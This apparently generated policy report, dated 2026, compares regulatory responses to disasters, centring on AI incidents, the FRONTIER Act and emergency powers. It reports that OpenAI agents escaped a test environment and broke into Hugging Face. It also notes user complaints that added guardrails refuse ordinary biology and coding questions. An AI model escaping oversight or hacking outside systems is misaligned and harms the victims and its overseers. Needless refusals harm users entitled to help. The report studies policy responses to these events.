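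The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if that person works in California, which is how the order applied to Anthropic's staff. The Commerce Department's export powers rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs who may receive American technology. The act sets no safety standard for AI models, so Anthropic had no published test to meet.

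Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing the company. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over the Pentagon's contract terms. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. This view has some merit, because a company that publicly calls its own model dangerous has weak grounds to object when officials take the warning seriously. But if Anthropic was right that the technique worked on other companies' models, a consistent safety policy would have covered them too.

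On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1. In return, Anthropic added guardrails that block some cybersecurity questions and pass them to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also committed to working with the government on standards for assessing the security of AI models. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions and restricting ordinary coding tasks.

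The directive came no more than three days after the product's release, but nobody had reported any harm from Fable 5, so there was no disaster to measure a lag from. The directive also left no general rule in place. The DeepLearning.AI article says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a "government-mandated preview" before their wider release in July, which suggests that the review process was less voluntary in practice than the June 2 order implied.

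### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

This report measures the lag from Hugging Face's disclosure, when the public learned of the harm. The lag could also start four days later, when OpenAI's role became known, because the attack became an argument for regulating AI only then. The two possible start dates are much further apart for thalidomide.

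House members responded almost at once, unveiling the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Companies would have to keep the technical ability to turn their systems off, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. Representative Ted Lieu of California plans to press the bill in the next Congress.

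In September, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri announced an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, to be answered by October 1. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Hawley called the company's test "reckless". Such an inquiry can expose what went wrong, but it imposes no duties on other developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

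Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) also introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. One of its sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited the escape of OpenAI's system from its testing environment "just this week", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

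Obernolte and Trahan had released a 269-page discussion draft of this bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). They then spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier models in response to comments. As with thalidomide and the Exxon Valdez, the event gave new urgency to a proposal that legislators already had.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that arises in one of several listed ways, such as the model helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without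 meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

Developers' duties would grow with their size. Any frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it is doing so. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need continuing assessment by a government-licensed organization. Violating the reporting and transparency requirements could cost up to $1 million a day.

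The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The secretary could follow it with a final order lasting 90 days and renew that order based on new findings. The developer would have ten days after receiving the provisional order to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

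These powers might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. The attack probably counts as a loss of control, which the bill lists as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would have had to report it. But if the company first had reason to blame its own agents on July 20, the report would not have been due until July 23, a week after Hugging Face told the public. To stop further tests, the secretary would have had to find that they threatened far greater harm than the attack had caused. The secretary could conceivably have treated the attack as evidence of that larger danger and issued an order, but OpenAI could reasonably have contested it.

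Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, another sponsor, also saw a gap. In August he asked for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on November 19 she published an outline, but not the full text, of a revision that changes the bill's treatment of state laws. The July version would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, while the revision would let stricter state laws remain in force. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.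 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the beginning of December. Losing his support would make it harder to present the bill to a Republican president as a bipartisan compromise.

Even if the president signed the bill quickly, the main duties of large developers would not start until a year after enactment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the first rules. If the president signed the bill at the start of 2027, the main duties would begin about 17 months after the attack. The licensed assessments would come later still, because the largest developers would have a year to comply after the department first licensed an organization able to do them. This schedule assumes the department would finish its rules on time, which agencies mostly failed to do in the first year after Dodd–Frank.

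### State laws

The states have enacted binding laws on frontier models, but none of the main ones originated with the Hugging Face attack.

Illinois passed its frontier model bill, SB 315, before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law requires safety audits. New York had finalized its RAISE Act by April. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to Mondaq and WXXI News. If legislators had passed either law in August, it would have looked like a fast response to the attack.

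California's laws are harder to classify because legislators introduced the bills in 2025, before the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom announced on September 9, 55 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that he had signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 1, 2028, independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and is meant to keep unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. The 55 days cover only the last stage of the legislative work, though the attack may have made the bills easier to pass or harder to veto.

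Neither law requires a kill switch. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required one. The two new laws also give the state a long time to prepare. The auditor registry does not have to exist until almost two and a half years after the attack. However, qualified auditors may be scarce at first, and an earlier deadline could have led to superficial audits.

Federal officials have been trying to limit state regulation. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On July 1, 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as overridden by federal law. Neither the order nor the proposed policy statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase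 State AI* (2026) points out, and the privacy group EPIC argues that the FTC has no power to override state law. Companies planning for 2028 still cannot be sure which duties will survive. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, worries that Congress will stop states from responding to new dangers. Criticizing a proposed three-year limit on state laws, he said "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

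### The White House accord and federal agencies

The Trump administration at first dealt with the companies in private. By early August it was working with them on undisclosed safety measures, and lawmakers complained that its strategy was "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). That month the White House gave a few companies an outline of the review process promised in the June 2 order. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked it to publish the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

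On September 29 Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to adopt four layers of protection: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. One stated aim is to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, which is what OpenAI's agents had done in July. But the accord is voluntary. It suggests only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

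The accord could still have some effect, since the six signatories include several of the leading developers. But like the airlines' voluntary safety programs, it may miss smaller companies, and it does not commit any developer that did not sign. A signatory that falls behind a competitor could also abandon the accord without breaking any law.

The executive order Trump signed the same day was binding, but it only changed the government's terminology. It replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is supposed to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

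On September 30, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An FTC investigation can end in an order against a company, but no order has been reported from this one. The investigation may not be a response to the attack, because Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role.

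On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a binding interim rule to address a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centers. The rule followed reports about Nvidia's dealings with China and has no evident connection with the events at Hugging Face.

| Date | Step | Days since July 16 | Force on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2, 2026 | Executive order on reviewing frontier models | Before | Voluntary |
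| June 12 | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before | Binding on Anthropic until June 30 |
| July 23 | Kill switch bill | 7 | Proposed |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act | 7 | Proposed |
| September 9 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | 55 | Enacted, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| September 29 | White House accord | 75 | Voluntary |
| September 30 | FTC investigation confirmed | 76 | None so far |
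| By November 5 | Anthropic's draft bill | 112 | Proposed by a company |
| November 16 | Interim rule on remote access to chips | 123 | Binding, but limited to export control |
| November 19 | Outline of the revised FRONTIER Act | 126 | Proposed |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 169 | Binding, but in preparation before July |

### Anthropic's draft and the next Congress

By early November Anthropic had given members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties similar to those in the FRONTIER Act, including safety plans, public reports and regular outside evaluation. The harm thresholds are the same.

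The main difference is who could stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. That would apparently rule out a repeat of the June directive, which the department imposed by letter. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders, as Anthropic has good reason to want, but the danger would continue while the department tried to persuade the court. The FRONTIER Act would let the department act before defending its decision in court.

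Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and will take over in January 2027. Their AI proposals vary widely. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public. Other proposals would make the companies behind AI agents liable for hacking, or have the government's standards institute write security standards for organizations that use agents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more than a dozen bills and frameworks on AI safety and cybersecurity.

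The new majorities are short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, and Senate Democrats need four more votes to end debate on an ordinary bill. Trump has opposed anything that could slow the industry. Democrats also disagree over whether federal law should override state laws and whether to create a new committee on AI. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (December 4, 2026) found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

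Congress could still act before January through the annual defense bill. The version the House passed on July 22 includes a program for reporting AI incidents, but only within the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had not begun debating the bill at that point. In November, House leaders from both parties backed adding chip export restrictions to the bill. Neither measure would set safety standards for frontier models in general.

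### Can a break-in count as a disaster?

Nobody is known to have died because of the Hugging Face attack or the weakness in Fable 5. The incidents disclosed by the leading AI companies were not catastrophes by the FRONTIER Act's standard. Baker Botts notes that they had not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

A near miss can still be a focusing event. Three Mile Island and the Alaska Airlines panel failure both led quickly to binding orders, although neither is known to have killed anyone. But in both cases an agency already licensed the product and could stop its use. The chemical release at Institute also killed nobody, but it followed Bhopal. AI has no licensing agency and has had no earlier disaster like Bhopal, so the attack is a weaker test of how governments respond to disaster.

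The attack's influence is also hard to isolate. Sources quoted by Semafor said the senators negotiating a bipartisan bill in September were moved largely by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but some were probably thinking of electricity bills.

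Going 141 days without a federal statute is not unusual. Sarbanes–Oxley took longer, counted from Enron's bankruptcy, as did the Drug Amendments of 1962, counted from the FDA's first warning. The lack of an emergency order is more unusual, since the SEC issued one within days of Lehman's failure and the FAA did so within days of the first 737 MAX crash. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could act as quickly, but its power over foreigners' access is poorly suited to agents that escape from their developer's own test.

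If Congress never passes a law in response, the Hugging Face attack will drop out of lists of regulatory lags, like the dust explosions that led to no OSHA rule. In August Trahan said that "Congress needs to act before the next major incident," in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. If a worse incident happens first and Congress then passes the FRONTIER Act within weeks, people will probably count from the later date, which would also leave out the Hugging Face attack and make the response look much faster than it was.

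## Emergency orders compared with permanent statutes

When Congress has not acted, as after the Hugging Face attack, only an agency using a power it already has can impose federal requirements within days. Some of these powers let an agency skip the usual steps of rulemaking, and others let it stop a particular product. The Interior Department used both kinds after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, and Congress never passed a drilling safety law to replace the department's measures.

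### Skipping public comment for good cause

The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency issue a binding rule without first inviting comments if it finds "for good cause" that inviting them would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". This exception changes only the procedure, so an agency cannot declare an emergency to gain power over a subject it has no authority to regulate.

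Agencies often use the good cause exception. *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) cites GAO figures showing that from 2003 to 2010 agencies published 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without a proposal. They claimed good cause for most of these, or about 27 percent of all rules in each group. Many of these rules had nothing to do with disasters, since the exception also covers minor technical changes.

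Danger to life is one of the stronger grounds for issuing a rule without public comment. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that the attorney general's original manual on the Administrative Procedure Act used an immediate safety problem as an example. But courts want evidence of a specific harm that would occur during the comment period, and are skeptical of an agency that has waited to act. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld FAA safety rules issued without comment after seven fatal helicopter accidents in nine months. The same court had rejected emergency FAA rules in 1989 because the agency had taken two years to issue them.

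Emergency rules usually take the form of an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments for a revised version. It has no automatic end date. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that agencies had not replaced 69 percent of the interim rules issued under President Obama or 82 percent of those issued in President Trump's first term. Seidenfeld (2023) argues that even when agencies do replace an interim rule, the new rule may be worse than one made in the ordinary way, because the interim rule changes the process that follows.

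If a court rejects an agency's claim of good cause, it usually cancels the rule. That risk has been smaller since 2020, when the Supreme Court decided in a health insurance case that an agency could largely fix the problem by taking comments afterward and issuing a final rule.

### Emergency airworthiness directives

The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. In an emergency, it sends the directive directly to the aircraft's owners, who must obey it as soon as they receive it. A separate provision of aviation law lets the head of the FAA issue emergency orders immediately, without the usual procedure, when safety requires it. The FAA used such an order to ground the 737 MAX.

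A directive lasts until the FAA withdraws or replaces it. The agency issues hundreds a year, but only a small share are emergency directives. An airline can ask a federal appeals court to review one, but it has little to gain from arguing that it should be allowed to fly a plane with a known defect. The helicopter case and the 1989 case both concerned rules about how people fly, so they are only indirect evidence of how a court would treat an emergency directive.

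### OSHA's emergency temporary standards

OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard without notice or hearings if workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. The emergency standard takes effect on publication and also serves as the proposal for a permanent one. OSHA is supposed to finish the permanent standard within six months, a small fraction of the time its standards usually take.

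The Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022) lists 11 emergency standards since 1971. Courts fully blocked five of them and struck down part of a sixth. Weak evidence was a common problem. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Past Battles Mean for OSHA’s Covid Vaccine Plan*, OSHA's 1973 standard on certain pesticides relied heavily on a Senate report about pesticide misuse in general, and the court wanted proof about the particular chemicals. For its 1983 asbestos standard, OSHA estimated that exposure over the next six months would eventually kill 80 workers. The court found too little support for that number and added that OSHA could have enforced its existing respirator rules. OSHA did not issue another emergency standard for more than 37 years.

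Nine COVID-19 relief bills included provisions that would have required OSHA to issue an emergency standard on the virus, but Congress left them out of the laws it passed (Congressional Research Service, 2021). On January 21, 2021, President Biden told OSHA to consider issuing one. Exactly five months later, more than a year into the pandemic, OSHA issued a standard for health care employers. It withdrew most of that standard in December because it could not finish a permanent one in time. A second standard, issued on November 5, required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested weekly. A federal appeals court suspended it the next day. After another court revived it, the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022, and OSHA withdrew it 12 days later.

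The older emergency standards fared better. Five from the 1970s survived in whole or in part, and OSHA followed each with a permanent standard within a year. They dealt with specific substances such as asbestos and vinyl chloride, and OSHA issued them before laws and court decisions added steps to its rulemaking.

Voluntary action by companies can also weaken the case for an emergency standard. In 2006 two unions asked for one on diacetyl, a butter flavoring linked to severe lung disease in popcorn workers. OSHA later told GAO that it might have been able to show grave danger, but that it would have been harder to prove the standard was necessary because manufacturers were already reducing or removing the chemical.

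### The FDA and imminent hazards

The Drug Amendments of 1962 let the Secretary of Health suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug poses "an imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary cannot delegate this decision to the FDA. After the suspension, the manufacturer gets prompt notice and the chance of an expedited hearing on whether to withdraw approval permanently, according to the government's *Defendants Supplemental Brief* (2026) in a Louisiana case. The law sets no time limit on the suspension.

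The secretary first used this power in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of acid in the blood. Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* gives the dates. In October 1976, an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended removing the drug from the market. A consumer group petitioned for its suspension on April 22, 1977, and the secretary ordered the suspension 94 days later, allowing another 90 days for patients to change treatment. FDA staff estimated that the drug was killing 4 to 60 people a month, and that waiting for the ordinary process could result in 10 to 700 deaths.

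Doctors and patients sued, arguing that the long delay showed there was no emergency. In *Forsham v. Califano*, Judge Corcoran (1977) refused to block the suspension. He reasoned that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary process could finish, even if there was no sudden crisis. That test was easier to meet than the one OSHA faced over asbestos, although the secretary also had better evidence, including figures from hospitals and the drug's manufacturers.

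The power is still rarely used. Another secretary, Margaret Heckler, declined to use it against two anti-inflammatory drugs and asked for new labels instead. According to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazoneoxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*, she declined because the risk of death from the blood disorders the drugs caused was within the range accepted in the phenformin decision. Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) describes the FDA's use of its suspension and withdrawal powers as rare, but suggests that the agency's suspension of a vaccine in 2025, under a separate law, may signal that it is more willing to use them.

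| Tool | Legal test | Duration | Use | In court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-cause rule | Prior comment is impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest | Until the agency replaces or repeals it | About 27% of rules, 2003–2010 | Courts read the exception narrowly but accept well-documented dangers |
| Emergency airworthiness directive | Unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the same design | Until the FAA replaces or withdraws it | A small share of several hundred directives a year | Airlines can seek review in an appeals court |
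| OSHA emergency standard | Grave danger, and a standard is necessary | Six months in practice | 11 since 1971 | Five blocked, one partly |
| FDA drug suspension | Imminent hazard to public health | No fixed limit | Rare, first in 1977 | Judge refused to block the first |

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed, failed to seal the well. Oil flowed until July 15.

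The Interior Department leased the seabed to oil companies and regulated their drilling. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act and the department's own regulations let it suspend work that threatened serious, irreparable or immediate harm. On May 28, Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium on new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. The order stopped work on 33 exploratory wells but let existing wells keep producing.

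Companies that supplied ships and services to the rigs sued, and on June 22 Judge Martin Feldman in New Orleans blocked the moratorium. He accepted that the department could suspend drilling when there was a threat, but found that it had not explained why the failure of one rig made all the others an immediate danger, or why it had set the cutoff at 500 feet. The department had also damaged its credibility with a safety report that gave the false impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium.

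An appeals court refused to restore the moratorium while the government appealed. On July 12 Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued a new suspension with a much longer explanation. The new order defined the rigs it covered by their type of blowout preventer instead of by water depth, but it stopped largely the same ones. He lifted it on October 12, seven weeks early. At the end of February 2011, after companies had shown they could contain a blowout, the department approved the first permit for the kind of deepwater well it had halted.

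| Date | Step | Time since the blowout |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2010 | Moratorium | 38 days |
| June 22, 2010 | Judge Feldman blocks it | 63 days |
| July 12, 2010 | Replacement order | 83 days |
| October 12, 2010 | Salazar lifts the suspension | 175 days |
| October 14, 2010 | Interim drilling safety rule | 177 days |
| August 22, 2012 | Final version of that rule | 2 years 4 months |
| April 29, 2016 | Well control rule | 6 years |
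| May 15, 2019 | Revised well control rule | 9 years |

The department wrote new safety requirements while the rigs were idle. It first issued them in a June notice to companies, which Feldman later ruled invalid because the department had not invited comments. By the time he ruled, it had published many of the same requirements as an interim final rule, citing good cause. The rule required an engineer to certify a well's design and an independent expert to verify that the blowout preventer could cut the drill pipe. A second rule, published a day later, required companies to adopt safety management programs. The department had proposed that rule in 2009, before the disaster.

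The well control rule of 2016 went further, tightening standards for the design, testing and repair of blowout preventers and requiring companies to monitor certain wells in real time from shore. Companies had several years to meet some of the requirements. The Trump administration proposed changes in May 2018 and made them final a year later. The revision kept about four fifths of the provisions but gave companies more flexibility over well pressure and monitoring. It also dropped a requirement that government-approved organizations verify certain equipment. In 2023 the Biden administration restored a few of the stricter requirements.

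Congress passed no comprehensive drilling safety statute. The House approved a bill on July 30, 2010, by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. A 2012 law sent most of the civil penalties from the spill to the Gulf Coast for restoration, without changing how companies drill.

### Do stopgap orders close the gap?

Defenders of emergency powers say that a stopgap order protects the public until a statute arrives. Orders that stop the dangerous activity do protect the public. A reactor that the NRC has shut down, a grounded 737 MAX and a suspended well cannot cause the accident the order is meant to prevent. The claim is weaker for orders that leave a product in use with new instructions, as the first 737 MAX directive did. The SEC's short-selling ban did not stop the lending that had caused the crisis.

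Often no statute follows an emergency order. After Deepwater Horizon, the Interior Department issued the permanent requirements. The emergency standards that OSHA successfully defended in the 1970s also led to permanent OSHA standards. An emergency order is therefore better understood as a temporary measure until the agency issues a permanent rule, and its value depends on whether the agency can finish that rule. The strongest example is the interim drilling rule, which bound companies until the final rule replaced it almost two years later.

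### Do they relieve the pressure for a statute?

Critics argue instead that emergency orders relieve the pressure for a statute and can end as quickly as they began. The response to Deepwater Horizon seems to fit this view. By the time Congress returned from its summer recess in September 2010, the well was no longer leaking, a moratorium had stopped the riskiest drilling, and many people on the Gulf Coast were more worried about the jobs lost to it.

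The Senate's inaction has other explanations, however, including a dispute over how much oil companies should have to pay for a spill and the Republican victory in the House that November. The 737 MAX is also a counterexample. President Trump signed the certification law 39 days after the FAA lifted a grounding that had lasted 20 months. Broad existing powers probably reduce the need for a statute more than any single order does. Interior and the NRC could write most of the rules they wanted without Congress, using the same powers that had let them issue fast orders.

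How quickly a restriction can be withdrawn depends on its legal form. Salazar could lift his suspension with a signature, and the Commerce Department lifted its directive on Fable 5 the same way after 18 days. Repealing a rule ordinarily requires a new proposal and public comments, which is why the 2019 revision took a year even though the administration was eager to make it. That protection may be weakening. The Congressional Research Service notes that in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the good-cause exception when repealing regulations they considered unlawful. A court could still reject such a repeal. A statute is harder to undo than an order or a rule because changing it takes a vote of Congress, but Congress has voted to weaken Dodd–Frank and to exempt two 737 MAX models from a deadline it had set.

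### Emergency authority over AI models

To issue emergency orders quickly, regulators have needed an existing legal power and a specific target they could identify. The NRC could act through licenses against eight named reactors, and the Interior Department could act through leases against 33 wells. Neither condition is fully met for AI models.

The government's strongest existing power is export control. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the department does not have to show good cause, and companies have fewer grounds to challenge its decisions in court. That makes an export order even easier to issue than Interior's moratorium. But the law governs only who receives a technology, so a developer that could reliably exclude foreigners might have kept its model running under the Fable 5 directive. That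 directive had no known precedent, so it is unclear how far this power extends.

Other laws fit less well:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, which an accident in an American company's own test does not.
- The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on the most powerful models, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Using the act to shut down a model would be a considerable stretch.
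- The FTC can ask a court to stop an unfair business practice, but it must show actual or likely substantial injury to consumers, and a judge has to agree before anything stops.

The FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill would supply the missing power. The FRONTIER Act's suspension order resembles the FDA's power over drugs, because the hearing would come after the order. Feldman's ruling shows why a company would want a judge to approve an order first, as Anthropic's draft proposes. But Interior needed 20 days after losing in court to produce a better-justified order, and under Anthropic's approach a dangerous model could stay in use during a similar delay.

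Any such power would still require evidence. The secretary could suspend phenformin because FDA staff had estimated how many people would die during the ordinary process. OSHA also had an estimate of deaths from asbestos, but it still lost in court. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a frontier model, and the known incidents have not killed anyone. Manufacturers' changes made an emergency order on diacetyl harder to justify, and companies' promises under the White House accord could have the same effect if Congress adopted a necessity test like OSHA's.

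If an emergency order targets an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, the model is as easy to identify as a grounded plane and easier to switch off. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 without recalling anything. A model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download is much harder to stop, because an order to the developer does not affect copies on other people's computers. A model still in testing is also hard to stop, because the government may not know it exists until something goes wrong, as with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

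It is also hard to tell which models share the danger. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, like Interior's 500-foot depth limit, is easy to measure but only loosely related to the risk. Interior had to replace its limit with a definition based on the equipment that had failed, and AI has no agreed equivalent yet. Anthropic's complaint in June that other models had the same weakness resembles an argument the phenformin plaintiffs made. Corcoran answered that the secretary could act against one dangerous drug before turning to others. That reasoning would probably help a government defend an order against a single model, but it would not make the other models safer in the meantime.

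## Phase-ins and exemptions for what already exists

An emergency order can stop a product immediately, but a permanent rule usually gives the owners of existing equipment years to comply. The table shows how much of the wait in the earlier cases came after the statute and how much came after the final rule or order. For every requirement based on a statute, more than half of the wait came after the president signed the statute.

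| Case and requirement | Trigger date to full compliance | Share after the statute | Share after the final rule or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: proof that older drugs work | Almost 65 years so far | 99% | 98% |
| Three Mile Island: Action Plan | 10 years 9 months, as utilities projected in 1985 | No statute | 79% |
| Bhopal: OSHA standard | 12 years 5 months | 52% | 42% |
| Bhopal: EPA rule | 14 years 6 months | 59% | 21% |
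| Exxon Valdez: double hulls | 25 years 9 months | 95% | Congress set the dates itself |
| Lehman: Volcker rule | Up to 13 years 10 months | 87% | 62% |
| Colgan: crew training | 10 years 1 month | 85% | 53% |
| Colgan: pilot records | Almost 15 years 7 months | 91% | 21% |

The share of time after the statute can include both the writing of the rule and the period allowed for compliance. The FAA spent nearly 11 years writing the pilot records rule and gave airlines a little over three more to comply. For double hulls, the whole wait after 1990 was time Congress chose to give shipowners. The percentages also describe the slowest part of each response. New drugs, for example, had to meet the effectiveness requirement as soon as Kennedy signed the law. The 737 MAX grounding had no phase-in.

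### Why lawmakers give owners time

Economists call a rule "vintage-differentiated" if it sets stricter standards for newer equipment than for older equipment. Grandfathering is the most common form. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, gives three reasons why such rules are common in American law. Building a control into a new plant is often cheaper than adding it to an old one. Changing the rules for someone who has already invested seems unfair. Existing owners also have more political influence than companies that have not yet built anything.

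Car owners in California defeated a plan in the 1960s to make them retrofit their cars, and future buyers of new cars are much harder to organize. Harvey (2016) reported that the law professor Richard Revesz described exempting existing polluters as partly "a way to buy the support of existing sources". Existing companies may even welcome a strict standard for new plants, because it raises their future competitors' costs. Legislators also want to avoid plant closures that voters can blame on them.

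A short deadline may also force owners to take usable equipment out of service while it waits to be rebuilt, because shipyards and workshops can handle only so many ships or rail cars a year.

These reasons justify a delay better than a permanent exemption. Owners who have had time to recover their investment have a weaker claim to special treatment, and competitors who must meet the stricter standard can object that the exemption is unfair to them. Nash and Revesz (2007) similarly conclude in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that fairness cannot justify exemptions that lack significant limits.

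### Why owners keep old equipment longer

Grandfathering also changes when owners replace their equipment. In Stavins' basic model, a company buys a machine only if its expected earnings after maintenance, discounted to the present, at least cover its price:

```
 T
 ∫ [R − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt  ≥  M
 0
```

Here R is the machine's yearly net revenue before maintenance, C(t) is the cost of maintaining it at age t, T is its age at retirement, M is its purchase price, and r is the interest rate. In a competitive industry, the owner retires the machine when its maintenance cost rises to equal its revenue.

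A stricter rule for new machines raises their price. Companies then buy new machines only if revenue per machine rises enough to cover the higher price. Owners of old machines earn the higher revenue too, so they can afford to maintain them for longer. Suppose a machine earns $10 million a year, and its annual maintenance cost starts at zero and rises by $500,000 each year. The owner retires it after 20 years, when maintenance costs as much as the machine earns. If revenue rises to $12 million a year, the owner keeps it for 24 years.

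This delay in replacing old machines can increase total pollution for a while if new machines would have been cleaner even without the rule. Stavins describes a 1982 estimate that stricter emission standards for new cars reduced new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years as people kept their old cars. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would otherwise have been, but emissions of all the pollutants studied were lower after six years.

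### Power plants under the Clean Air Act

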